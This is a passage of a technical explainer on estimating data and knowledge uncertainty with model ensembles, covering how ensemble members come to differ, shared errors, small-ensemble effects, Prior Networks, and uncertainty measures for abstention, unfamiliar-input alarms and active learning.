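In the Bayesian ideal, the ensemble members are independent draws from the posterior over parameters. Parameter settings that fit the training data badly have almost no posterior probability, so the draws make similar predictions wherever data are plentiful. Where data are scarce, many different predictions remain consistent with them, so the draws can differ.

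Fitting a straight line shows this. Suppose there are 100 training points spread evenly between x = −1 and x = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the prior favours no line over any other. Lines drawn from the posterior then vary in height at x = 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their slopes vary with a standard deviation of about 0.17, so their heights at x = 10 vary by about 1.7. The lines therefore disagree about seventeen times as much at x = 10, far from the data, as at x = 0, even though the model was given no labels marking unfamiliar inputs.

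But the result depends on the model class. Horizontal lines would disagree by only 0.1 at x = 10. If the true curve bends sharply at x = 2, the straight lines will be wrong at x = 10 by an amount unrelated to 1.7. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) points out that mutual information is a meaningful measure of knowledge uncertainty only if the prior and the assumed form of the data are right.

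### Where the variety comes from

Nobody can draw exact samples from the posterior over a large network's weights, so practitioners make ensemble members differ in other ways. In a deep ensemble, each member starts from different random weights and usually trains on the examples in a different order.

A linear model with two inputs shows why starting weights matter. Let the prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose x₂ is zero in every training example. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight according to its effect on the training error. Here w₂ has no effect, so it keeps its random starting value. After training, all members agree on w₁ and on every training example. On a new input with x₂ = 1, their predictions differ by exactly as much as their starting values of w₂.

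The members therefore disagree only about w₂, which the data don't determine, and this is what a user wants. But the size of the disagreement depends on an arbitrary choice, the spread of the starting values. Starting values with a standard deviation of 0.1 give predictions that vary by 0.1, and starting values ten times as spread out give ten times the disagreement. A Bayesian whose prior on w₂ has a standard deviation of 0.5 would report 0.5 in both cases. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, would pull w₂ to zero in every member, so the disagreement would vanish even though there are still no data about x₂.

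*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that when the training objective singles out one solution, disagreement goes to zero as training continues, however many members there are. It also proves that when the objective doesn't single out one solution, a linear ensemble's variance differs from the Bayesian variance by a factor of (α/τ)², where α is the scale of the starting weights and τ is the standard deviation of the prior. Practical ensembles fall between these two cases because people stop training early and tune α. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that posterior sampling can also find uncertainty that deep ensembles miss when networks have more parameters than the problem needs.

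Bootstrap resampling trains each member on its own random sample, drawn with replacement from the training set, so some examples appear several times and about 37 per cent don't appear. The members tend to agree on patterns that many examples support and differ where predictions depend on only a few examples.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units at each training step. If it is left on after training, running the same input several times gives a different prediction each time. In *Self-Distribution Distillation*, Fathullah and Gales (2022) note that this method takes much less compute to train than a deep ensemble but generally performs less well.

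In the standard random version of gradient boosting, each new tree fits a random subset of the examples, so ensemble members trained with different seeds differ. Malinin and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that these models resemble draws from the posterior. They therefore also use Langevin boosting, which adds random noise to the errors that each tree fits and slightly shrinks the existing model before adding the tree. With the right settings for the noise and shrinkage, the probability of ending at a given model approaches its posterior probability as the number of trees grows. In their tests, though, the two kinds of ensemble were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

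The same experiments also produced less useful disagreement. On an artificial dataset of three interlocking spirals, knowledge uncertainty was high in some regions without training data, but it also rose slightly along the borders between classes. Malinin and colleagues suggest that this happens because each model places the border slightly differently. This disagreement reflects a lack of knowledge about where the border lies, but a detector for unfamiliar inputs shouldn't respond to it.

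### How much is due to training randomness?

A deep ensemble trains every member on the same data, so it can't show how the predictions would have changed with a different sample. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) measured how much uncertainty this leaves out.

One bootstrap estimator of knowledge uncertainty trains many models, each with fresh random weights on the training examples, and computes the mutual information across them. Random weighting trains each network on every example, which resampling does not. The ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian mutual information has been proved to approach one as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the model class contains the true model and that the data can identify the parameters. The paper that presents the proof concedes that both assumptions look doubtful for deep networks.

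The chain rule from the previous section then splits the estimate into two parts. Members trained on the same weighted dataset form a group and differ only in their random seeds. One part is the disagreement between the groups' averages, which comes from the data, and the other is the disagreement within groups, which comes from training randomness. A deep ensemble's mutual information has the same form as the within-group part, but its members train on the original, unweighted data.

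For the CIFAR-10 photographs, Jain and Bates trained ten networks on each of ten weighted datasets, plus an ordinary ensemble of ten. They did the same for skin lesions and news articles, but used groups of four for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs. For each test input, they computed the data part, the training part and the ordinary ensemble's estimate, then compared their sizes by fitting straight lines through the origin.

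| Dataset | Data part ÷ training part | Deep ensemble ÷ training part | Rank correlation of deep ensemble and training part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

On these figures, training randomness made up roughly 65 to 83 per cent of the estimated knowledge uncertainty. The ordinary ensemble recovered from about 54 per cent of that total for skin lesions to 78 per cent for CIFAR-10.

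The data part is probably even smaller than it looks. An average over ten seeds still contains a tenth of the seed variance, which is included in the estimated data effect. Subtracting it would reduce the CIFAR-10 ratio from 0.21 to about 0.11, and the ImageNet ratio, with only four seeds, from 0.50 to about 0.25.

Jain and Bates conclude that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. A bigger ensemble averages out the seeds' effect on the combined prediction, but it doesn't make the individual members agree. The training part also depends on the data. In the two-input example above, the seeds mattered only because x₂ was always zero, and a few examples with other values would have removed the disagreement.

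### What few members cost

The previous section noted that five members understate small disagreements by about a fifth. The reason is that the members' spread is measured around their own average, which lies closer to them than the average of all the models that training could produce. Suppose those models' predictions for some input have variance V. Independent members lie, on average, at a squared distance of V from the true average. The average of M members lies at a squared distance of V/M from it. The spread around their own average is the difference:

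expected variance of the members = V − V/M = V × (M − 1)/M

An ensemble of M members captures a fraction (M − 1)/M of the variance on average, which is half for two members, 80 per cent for five and 90 per cent for ten. When disagreements are small, approximately the same factor applies to mutual information. Multiplying by M/(M − 1) corrects the average, but the total must increase by the same amount so that the parts still add up.

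The correction doesn't help when the members happen to agree. Suppose four in five training runs produce a network that gives "dog" a probability of 1, and the rest produce a network that gives "cat" a probability of 1. The true mutual information is 0.72 bits. The chance that five members all choose "dog" is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, and the estimate is then zero. With ten members the chance is 11 per cent, and with twenty it is about 1 per cent. A safety alarm based on five members would therefore miss about a third of such inputs, which is worse than underestimating the mutual information by a fifth on average.

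Disagreement cannot exceed the ceilings mentioned in the previous section, and a small ensemble may not reach them. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) work out which values are possible when every member is certain of its answer. With two classes the ceiling is one bit, but the most even split among five such members is three against two, which gives 0.97 bits.

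Christensen and colleagues also found that a small ensemble can't produce every combination of data and knowledge uncertainty. Suppose four of five members are certain that a picture shows a dog and the fifth gives "dog" 90 per cent. The averaged prediction is 98 per cent and the total uncertainty is 0.141 bits. All of it comes from the fifth member's prediction, yet the formula assigns 0.094 bits to data and 0.048 to knowledge. An ensemble of fifty could reach the same average with 49 members certain of "dog" and one certain of "cat", and then the whole 0.141 bits would be knowledge uncertainty. With five members and two classes, data uncertainty is always the larger part when the total is below about 0.38 bits. The formula therefore attributes most of a confident ensemble's uncertainty to data, partly because the ensemble has so few members.

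Ensemble size may matter less than this suggests. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) reports fairly stable estimates on a tabular problem for ensembles of 2 to 50 members. A constant factor also leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, so it matters mainly when someone compares ensembles of different sizes or reuses a threshold after changing the number of members.

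#### Members with a shared history

Both calculations assume that the members are independent. If the predictions of every pair of members have correlation ρ, the expected variance falls further, to V × (1 − ρ) × (M − 1)/M. With ten members and a correlation of 0.9, it is only 9 per cent of V.

Virtual ensembles also have correlated members. Malinin and colleagues proposed them as a way to get an ensemble from one boosted model, which is a running sum of trees. Stopping the sum early gives a slightly less trained model. From a model with 1,000 trees, they took the sums up to tree 550, 600 and so on to 1,000, which gives ten members. Computing all ten predictions takes no longer than computing the last one, because the program passes through the earlier sums anyway. But all ten members share their first 550 trees, and neighbouring members differ by only 50 trees. Taking every fiftieth sum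 instead of every sum reduces the correlation but doesn't remove it.

One test used two features with nine possible values each. Most of the 81 combinations had 1,000 training examples, but a heart-shaped block had none. Knowledge uncertainty from ten independent models perfectly separated this block from the other combinations. The virtual ensemble's knowledge uncertainty also separated it perfectly, although the values were far smaller. On the spiral dataset, the virtual ensemble struggled to distinguish regions without data from class borders, and on real data it was usually worse than independent models at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

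Neural networks show the same effect. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained some language models together up to a certain point, then separately on different orderings of the data. The later the models separated, the less they disagreed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues infer that methods that create variations of one nearly finished network will also understate disagreement.

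### Errors that all the members share

Disagreement between ensemble members can't reveal an error that they all make, even if the ensemble is very large and its members are independent. The members' average squared error always equals the squared error of their mean prediction plus the variance of their predictions. Suppose the right answer is 10 and three members predict 4, 5 and 6. Their squared errors are 36, 25 and 16, which average 25.67. The squared error of the mean prediction is 25 and the variance is 0.67, so disagreement accounts for less than 3 per cent of the average squared error.

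A shared error can also appear as data uncertainty. In regression, each member learns its variance from the errors it makes in training. If the members are too rigid to follow a curve and miss it by 2 in some region, they learn a variance of about 4 there, even when the data contain no noise. *Position* (2025), which argues that methods for estimating knowledge uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, demonstrates this on artificial data with almost no noise. Where the members of a deep ensemble shared a bias, the estimated data uncertainty was high and the estimated knowledge uncertainty was low. An engineer who trusted those estimates would stop collecting data or improving the model, even though the problem needed a better model.

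Liu, Kioumourtzoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate Uncertainty Estimation and Decomposition in Ensemble Learning*, try to estimate the shared error directly. They add a correction term to the ensemble's prediction and fit it to the remaining errors. The term corrects the bias near observations, but far from them it returns to zero and its uncertainty grows. They used the method to combine three existing models of fine-particle air pollution in eastern Massachusetts. It needs nearby measured outcomes, so it can't correct a shared error in a region without them.

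The design of the model can force agreement as well. A decision tree splits each feature at thresholds within the range of the training data, so every value beyond the last threshold gets the same prediction. Boosted tree models that agree at the edge of the data therefore still agree on inputs far beyond it. Graph neural networks, which predict something about each point in a network partly from its neighbours, tend to smooth out differences. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained members made very similar predictions. Even when the inputs shifted away from the training data and errors grew, averaging the members improved the log loss by less than 3 per cent. Ensembles of reward models, which score the outputs of other AI systems, can also err together.

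#### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning seems likely to cause shared errors. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, such as a grassy background in photographs of cows. If every ensemble member learns to associate grass with cows, they would probably make the same mistakes.

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, found nearly the opposite in a small experiment. They sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) and trained ensembles of three small networks on 10,000 images. In some training sets they added a shortcut by colouring whole images red, green or blue according to class. They then tested the networks on uncoloured zeros, a digit absent from all the training sets.

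Without the shortcut, the ensembles' uncertainty readings for the zeros varied widely, and few images caused full disagreement. When colour marked 95 or 100 per cent of the training images, the members gave confident but conflicting answers to most of the zeros in the published charts, which cover the least confident fifth of predictions, so knowledge uncertainty was close to its maximum and data uncertainty was close to zero. The networks had learned little about shape. When colour marked every training image, their accuracy on uncoloured digits fell from 97 to 41 per cent (guessing would give 33 per cent).

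The likely explanation is that the test images lacked the shortcut. Networks that had learned to rely on colour had none to use, so their answers depended on chance differences in training, as w₂ did in the linear example. If the zeros had been green, all three members might well have confidently put them in the class 4 to 6. The experiment didn't test this, but Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that members can all rely on the same shortcut. They saw something similar when the shortcut was a single coloured pixel in every training image. The members disagreed early in training and began to agree later.

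Disagreement can therefore expose a shortcut when the cue is missing, but there is little reason to expect members to disagree when the cue is present and misleading, which is probably the more dangerous case.

### Larger models disagree less

Averaging can hide disagreement, as the previous section showed by pairing members with confident but opposite predictions. Kirsch tested ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. He took 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and divided them into 24 groups of one, then 12 groups of two, and so on up to two groups of twelve, treating each group's average as one prediction. As the groups grew, their mutual information on photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on, shrank towards zero and became slightly worse at detecting those photographs. The shrinkage is inevitable because averages over ever larger groups all approach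 the same limit.

Kirsch also suggests, more speculatively, that a wide network behaves like an ensemble internally, because each layer adds up the contributions of many units. He trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and varied the width of a layer. Increasing the width hardly changed accuracy but lowered mutual information, both on the familiar digits and on pictures of clothing and house numbers. Even so, ranking images by mutual information separated clothing from digits slightly better in the wider ensembles.

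To test the idea further, Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide network by choosing different subsets of its weights. Together they recovered most of the mutual information of a full ensemble of equally wide networks. As he says, this fits his explanation but doesn't prove it. The search rewarded differences between the sub-networks, so it might have produced variety that had no part in the original network's predictions.

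Kirsch also cites a theory of infinitely wide networks in which, he says, every random initialization leads to the same final function. This holds only if the networks' outputs before training are negligible. Otherwise, the random initial function still affects predictions where the data don't constrain them, so width alone may not remove disagreement.

Later work on larger networks found the same decline. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers of four sizes, from 4 million to 41 million parameters, on seven of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and in the handwritten digits, and used the other three classes from each dataset as unfamiliar inputs. Data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty both fell as model size increased, but knowledge uncertainty fell faster, to about 20 per cent of the total in the largest models. Accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar classes both improved.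 Christensen and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the effect described above, since larger models make more confident predictions and the measured knowledge uncertainty can't be high with only a few confident members.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared how disagreement and error decline as language models grow, using models from five publicly available families. They split a model's avoidable error into a part that averaging several models removes, which measures disagreement, and a part that remains because the models share it. With each tenfold increase in parameters, disagreement fell by roughly 24 to 37 per cent, depending on the family, and the shared error by roughly 42 to 53 per cent. Disagreement therefore made up a growing share of the avoidable error. The exact shares are uncertain because they depend on an estimate of how unpredictable text would be to a perfect model.

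These findings are compatible because Christensen and colleagues measure disagreement as a share of all uncertainty, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure it as a share of avoidable error. Lower disagreement in a larger model may partly reflect better knowledge. But a disagreement threshold chosen for a small model will probably be too high for a larger one, and needs to be reset.

### Single models that imitate an ensemble

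Running many networks for every prediction takes a lot of computation, so several methods train one network to provide both data and knowledge uncertainty. Most use a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities with one positive parameter per class. The parameters' proportions give the average prediction, and their sum determines how tightly the distribution clusters around that average. With two classes and parameters (1, 1), every probability of "dog" is equally likely, and the knowledge uncertainty is 0.28 bits. With (100, 100), the average is still 50 per cent, but nearly all the probability lies close to it, and the knowledge uncertainty is 0.004 bits. A network that outputs such parameters is called a Prior Network.

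Ensemble distribution distillation trains a Prior Network to copy an existing ensemble. Malinin and colleagues record every member's prediction for each training input, then train the Prior Network to output the Dirichlet that makes those predictions most probable. One run of the Prior Network gives both data and knowledge uncertainty. The copy can only be approximate. If half the members predict 30 per cent and half predict 70, no Dirichlet can match them, because for two classes it can't have two separate peaks between 0 and 1. The Prior Network also learns from training inputs, where good members mostly agree, and has to generalise to inputs where they disagree. Fathullah and Gales add that many modern networks fit their training data almost perfectly and very confidently, which leaves little diversity to copy. Their method creates diversity by adding random noise inside a single network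 during training, so the result depends on the strength of the noise.

Jain and Bates also estimated how one trained network's parameters would change under different weightings of the data, without retraining it. This method's estimate of knowledge uncertainty was about a tenth of the one from dropout. They suspect this is because an estimate from a single network leaves out training randomness, which made up the larger part of knowledge uncertainty in their main experiments.

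Prior Networks can also be trained without an ensemble. Malinin and Gales originally trained the network to output a concentrated Dirichlet for familiar inputs and a flat one for a chosen set of unfamiliar inputs. Its estimate of knowledge uncertainty therefore depends on which unfamiliar inputs the designer thought to include.

Evidential learning removes even that requirement and trains the Dirichlet on ordinary labelled examples. Jain and Bates mention a 2024 study by Jürgens and colleagues that checked such networks against bootstrapped models. There is reason to doubt that the two will match, because an ordinary label gives information about the average prediction but none about how spread out the Dirichlet should be.

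Suppose half the labels for some kind of picture are "cat" and half are "dog". One natural loss is the surprise at the label, averaged over all the predictions that the Dirichlet allows. For parameters (1, 1) it is 1.44 bits, for (10, 10) it is 1.04 bits, and it approaches 1 bit as the parameters grow. Minimising this loss therefore concentrates the Dirichlet further and further, pushing knowledge uncertainty towards zero. The average loss is the same for four such pictures as for four million, so this happens however little data there is. Another possible loss is the surprise of the averaged prediction alone. It is exactly 1 bit for all of these Dirichlets, so training does not determine their spread. Designers usually add a penalty that pulls the Dirichlet back towards a flat one, and the reported knowledge uncertainty then depends on the penalty's strength.

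## Which measure should trigger abstention, an alarm or a request for data?

The right measure depends on what a system can do about its uncertainty. If it must choose immediately and the loss from each mistake is fixed, only the averaged prediction matters. Separating data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty is useful when the system or its operator can gather more information before choosing.

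### The value of learning more

Suppose a classifier must label a picture "dog" or "cat", and a wrong label carries a loss of 10. If an ensemble member gives "dog" a probability of p, that member's expected loss from answering "cat" is 10p. Averaging this over the members gives ten times their average probability, so the ensemble's expected loss depends only on the averaged prediction. The same holds when the classifier can abstain. If abstaining carries a loss of 2, the classifier should abstain whenever the more likely label's average probability is below 80 per cent, whether or not the members agree.

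Now suppose the operator can find out which member is right before choosing. With an averaged prediction of 0.5, choosing without this information has an expected cost of 5. If every member predicts 0.5, the information is worth 0, because the best call still fails half the time whichever member is right. If half the members predict 0.99 and half predict 0.01, the classifier can follow the right ones and be wrong only 1% of the time. The expected cost falls from 5 to 0.1, so the information is worth 4.9. If the information costs 1, the operator should buy it in the second case but not the first.

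| Members' probability of "dog" | Expected cost of choosing now | Value of learning which member is right | Value of learning the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

No one can look up which member is right, but labels for similar inputs provide some of that information. The last column gives the value of learning the outcome for this picture, for example from the animal's owner. That value doesn't depend on whether the members agree.

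In the bottom row, the members disagree, with a mutual information of 0.047 bits, but learning which one is right is worth nothing because they all favour "dog" and the classifier would make the same call. Different losses could change this. If calling a cat a dog has a loss of 40 and calling a dog a cat has a loss of 10, "dog" has the lower expected loss only when its probability is above 80 per cent. The members at 0.9 and 0.7 then favour different calls, and learning which is right reduces the expected loss by 2.5.

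*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* concludes that the choice of loss determines which uncertainty measure to use. The usual measures of knowledge uncertainty correspond to particular losses. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain that for a Bayesian model, mutual information is the expected excess loss over the best possible predictor when the loss is the surprise at the outcome. The variance of the members' means is the same quantity for squared error. Mutual information therefore equals the value of learning which member is right, if the penalty for a bad forecast is measured in bits of surprise. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of such values at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments, and credits Morris DeGroot with extending Lindley's information measure to arbitrary losses.

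All of these values are valid only if the members' equal weights match their real chances of being right. If every member shares an error, the calculation will undervalue further information.

### Abstaining from likely errors

C. K. Chow showed in 1970 that a classifier allowed to decline cases should decline those with the highest expected loss. This favours total uncertainty as the trigger for abstention, since a wrong answer does the same harm whether it comes from noise in the data or the model's lack of knowledge. The brown smudge and the infrared dog both have an averaged prediction of 0.5, so to avoid errors, a classifier should decline both.

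Knowledge uncertainty may deserve extra weight when declined cases go to a larger model. Paplhám and colleagues divide the expected loss on an input into the part that even the best possible predictor would incur and the remainder, which they call regret. For the smudge, the regret is zero because no predictor could do better than a coin toss. For the infrared dog, all of the expected loss is regret. A larger model that receives the same picture can help with the infrared dog but not with the smudge, so the operator would want to decline the cases with the highest regret.

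Paplhám and colleagues prove that a classifier with limits on both its error and its regret should rank inputs by a weighted sum of data uncertainty (the unavoidable error) and knowledge uncertainty (the regret). Knowledge uncertainty always gets at least as much weight as data uncertainty, so ranking by data uncertainty alone is never right under these limits. The weights can range from equal, which gives total uncertainty, to all on knowledge uncertainty. However, the theorem applies to the true quantities, and an ensemble's estimates may rank inputs quite differently.

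The choice of measure for total uncertainty also affects which predictions a classifier declines to make. With three classes, a prediction of 50, 50 and 0 per cent has an entropy of 1 bit, and one of 60, 20 and 20 per cent has 1.37 bits. But the most probable class is wrong 50 per cent of the time in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. If all errors are equally bad, the classifier should decline the first before the second, whereas ranking by entropy would do the opposite. With only two classes, ranking by entropy and ranking by probability of error give the same order. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, also conclude that the uncertainty measure used for abstention should ideally match the task's loss.

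#### The prediction-rejection ratio

Researchers often score abstention by the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which Malinin introduced in 2019. They rank the test inputs by uncertainty and replace the model's predictions with correct answers, starting with the most uncertain. The error rate falls in a straight line on average if they replace predictions in random order, and fastest if they replace all the wrong ones first. The PRR is the area between the uncertainty measure's error curve and the random line, as a percentage of the area between the fastest-falling curve and that line. A score of 100 is perfect, 0 is no better than random, and a negative score is worse than random.

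For example, suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and two are wrong. If the two errors have the highest and fourth-highest uncertainty, the first area is 0.06 and the second is 0.08, so the PRR is 75. For classification, the PRR is easier to interpret after halving it and adding 50, which gives the percentage chance that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Here that is 87.5 per cent.

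#### An early test with boosted trees

Malinin and colleagues compared how well total uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty detect errors on 18 datasets, eight for classification and ten for regression. Each ensemble had ten gradient boosting models of 1,000 trees. On Adult, where the task is to predict from census records whether a person has a high income, total uncertainty had a PRR of 72 and knowledge uncertainty 49. A randomly chosen error therefore had a higher total uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction 86 per cent of the time, but a higher knowledge uncertainty only about 75 per cent of the time. Malinin and colleagues found that total uncertainty detected errors better on all the datasets, which they expected because errors come from both noise and lack of knowledge.

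Someone who only wants a model to abstain may not need an ensemble. On Adult, a single boosted model also had a PRR of 72, and over the 18 datasets the ensembles had little or no advantage. Malinin and colleagues say this is because a boosted model is already a sum of many trees, and because the knowledge uncertainty was usually so small compared with the data uncertainty that adding it hardly changed the ranking.

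Later comparisons mostly agree. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses a version of the PRR in which lower is better. With a logarithmic loss, the average PRR was about 0.32 for total uncertainty, between 0.33 and 0.36 for data uncertainty, depending on how it was estimated, and about 0.40 for knowledge uncertainty. Data uncertainty was almost as good as total uncertainty, while knowledge uncertainty was clearly worse.

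The measures do not always differ so visibly. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) tested ensembles of ten boosted models on 23 datasets with ordered classes, such as grades. Declining the most uncertain cases steadily improved accuracy whichever of the three measures was used to rank them, and the resulting curves were highly correlated, as an ImageNet benchmark also found in 2024.

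Ordered classes are another example of matching the measure to the loss. Suppose a disease has five grades of severity. A prediction split evenly between grades 1 and 5 has an entropy of 1 bit, and one spread evenly over all five grades has 2.32 bits. But the best single guess is off by an average of two grades in the first case and only 1.2 in the second. In the 23-dataset comparison, the best overall measure was the sum of the variances of the yes-or-no questions at each boundary between classes (such as "is it above grade 2?"). Measures that took the distance between classes into account did significantly better when the penalty for an error grew with distance, but showed no significant difference when every error counted the same.

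### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs has to distinguish them from familiar ones, including familiar inputs that are hard to predict. The alarm goes off when an uncertainty measure exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that set off the alarm against the share of familiar inputs that do, across all possible thresholds. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher on the measure than a random familiar one.

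Real unfamiliar inputs are hard to find for tabular data, so Malinin and colleagues made artificial ones. For most datasets, they took rows from a collection of song measurements, rescaled the numbers using the averages and variances of the training data, and filled in categories such as occupation at random. They mixed these rows with an equal number of ordinary test cases. On the Adult dataset, the AUROC for detecting the artificial rows was 0.89 with knowledge uncertainty and 0.52, barely above chance, with total uncertainty.

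The table gives results for the ordinary random ensembles on six of the datasets.

| Dataset | PRR, total | PRR, knowledge | AUROC, total | AUROC, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 72 | 49 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| KDD-Appetency | 69 | 64 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Kick | 44 | 34 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Power-p | 31 | 8 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Amazon | 70 | 64 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Kin8nm | 59 | 18 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Over all 18 datasets, the average AUROC was 0.85 for knowledge uncertainty and 0.68 for total uncertainty. Total uncertainty probably did worse because it is mostly data uncertainty in these models. A census record of someone close to the income threshold has high total uncertainty, while a meaningless row may get a confident prediction from every model. Those predictions may still differ a little, and knowledge uncertainty measures only that difference.

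Kin8nm, a dataset of simulated robot arm movements, is an exception. Both measures scored below 0.5, so the meaningless rows tended to receive slightly lower uncertainty scores than the real ones. The models may have agreed on these rows, as boosted trees tend to do outside the range of their training data.

The kind of ensemble can also change which measure does better. On Amazon, knowledge uncertainty was slightly better than total uncertainty in the ordinary ensemble, but it scored 0.74 against 0.86 with Langevin boosting and 0.67 against 0.86 with the virtual ensemble, which takes its members from a single boosted model. Langevin boosting also reversed the order on the Year dataset, where knowledge uncertainty scored 0.57 against 0.60. With virtual ensembles, knowledge uncertainty was worse than total uncertainty on seven of the ten regression datasets, and on one of them, Energy, it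 scored only 0.32. The advantage of knowledge uncertainty therefore depends on having members that differ enough.

#### Later results

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier also found mutual information to be the best measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The study of ordered classes used Malinin and colleagues' method for generating artificial rows. It found that entropy-based measures of knowledge uncertainty clearly beat variance-based ones at this task, although variance-based measures did better for abstention. A system that both abstains and raises alarms may therefore need a different formula for each, even if both use the same ensemble.

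Smaller changes in the data may not raise knowledge uncertainty noticeably. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compared several methods, including deep ensembles and BatchEnsemble, a smaller design whose members share most of their weights. When the test data shifted away from the training data, knowledge uncertainty rose substantially on the Phoneme dataset but hardly at all on Adult and Breast Cancer. An alarm that detects rows of song measurements given to a model trained on Adult might therefore miss a gradual change in the population.

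In theory, knowledge uncertainty is only a proxy for what an alarm should measure. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best possible detector ranks each input by how much more probable it is under the unfamiliar distribution than under the familiar one. That ratio doesn't depend on the outcomes the model predicts. A photograph of a dog in snow may be unlike anything in the training set and still be easy to classify, so the members rightly agree and the alarm misses it. That does no harm if the alarm is meant to prevent misclassification. If it is meant to detect a faulty camera or a tampered image, a separate detector that uses only the inputs is probably better.

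The same paper tested fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10H, whose human labels make it possible to estimate the regret on each image. Methods that ranked near the top at finding unfamiliar inputs could rank near the bottom at finding inputs with high regret. A good AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a method finds the errors a better model would avoid.

AUROC also does not show how often an alarm will be false. Suppose one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, and a threshold flags 90 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs and 10 per cent of the familiar ones. Then only about one alarm in 112 is genuine. The experiments above used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so an operator needs to set the threshold according to the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in real use.

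### Choosing what to label

In active learning, a model starts with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool. After each round of training, it scores the pool, someone labels the highest-scoring inputs, and training starts again. The BALD rule of Houlsby and colleagues uses mutual information as the score, so it picks the infrared dog over the brown smudge. All the members already give the smudge even odds, so another label for it would do little to show which member is more accurate.

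This follows the logic of the value-of-information table, since a label is worth buying for what it reveals about the members. But mutual information concerns only the input itself, while the purpose of labelling is to improve predictions on future inputs. Paplhám and colleagues note that the best rule for buying a single label is to estimate how much it would reduce the error of the retrained model overall. A badly corrupted picture might cause great disagreement and still not be worth labelling, because nothing like it will appear again. Buying labels in batches creates another problem. A hundred nearly identical infrared pictures would all score highly, although a few of them might be enough. (Whether the uncertainty that BALD measures is really the part that more data would remove is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

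Recent evidence doesn't clearly favour knowledge uncertainty for requesting data. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran active learning on two tabular datasets and CIFAR-10 in the benchmark that accompanies *probly*, a software library. Every run began with 1,000 labelled examples and added 1,000 per round, for ten rounds on the tabular data and nine on CIFAR-10.

On the tabular data, choosing examples by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing them by knowledge uncertainty. No method beat an ordinary single network with margin sampling, which picks the inputs whose two most probable classes are closest in probability. Most didn't even beat the same network trained on randomly chosen examples.

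On CIFAR-10, ensembles clearly beat the single network with margin sampling, but mainly because they were better predictors, since they matched it even with randomly chosen examples. Total uncertainty again did at least as well as knowledge uncertainty, though the gap was smaller than on one of the tabular datasets. Hofman and colleagues suggest that the gap was smaller because CIFAR-10 contains little data uncertainty. They also suggest that total uncertainty does well overall because data uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are especially useful. They caution that a rule can only be as good as the estimates it uses, so knowledge uncertainty may have done no better because it was estimated poorly, not because selecting examples by it is wrong in principle.

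Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) found instead that knowledge uncertainty consistently beat other measures in active learning when it was based on zero-one loss, which counts a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0. For two classes, that measure is the third column of the value-of-information table divided by ten. It is positive only when members favour different classes, so it is zero for two members at 0.9 and 0.7. This may reconcile the two papers, since inputs on which members favour different classes also tend to lie near a boundary. Mutual information also counts disagreement that changes no decision, which would explain why it did worse.

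The size of the labelling budget and the quality of the first model probably matter too. For now, anyone planning to use BALD should compare it with margin sampling and random choice on their own data.

#### More examples or more detail

A request for data can be for better inputs instead of labels. Jain and Bates write that when data uncertainty is high, a confident prediction requires richer data, not just more data. For the brown smudge, that would mean a sharper photograph.

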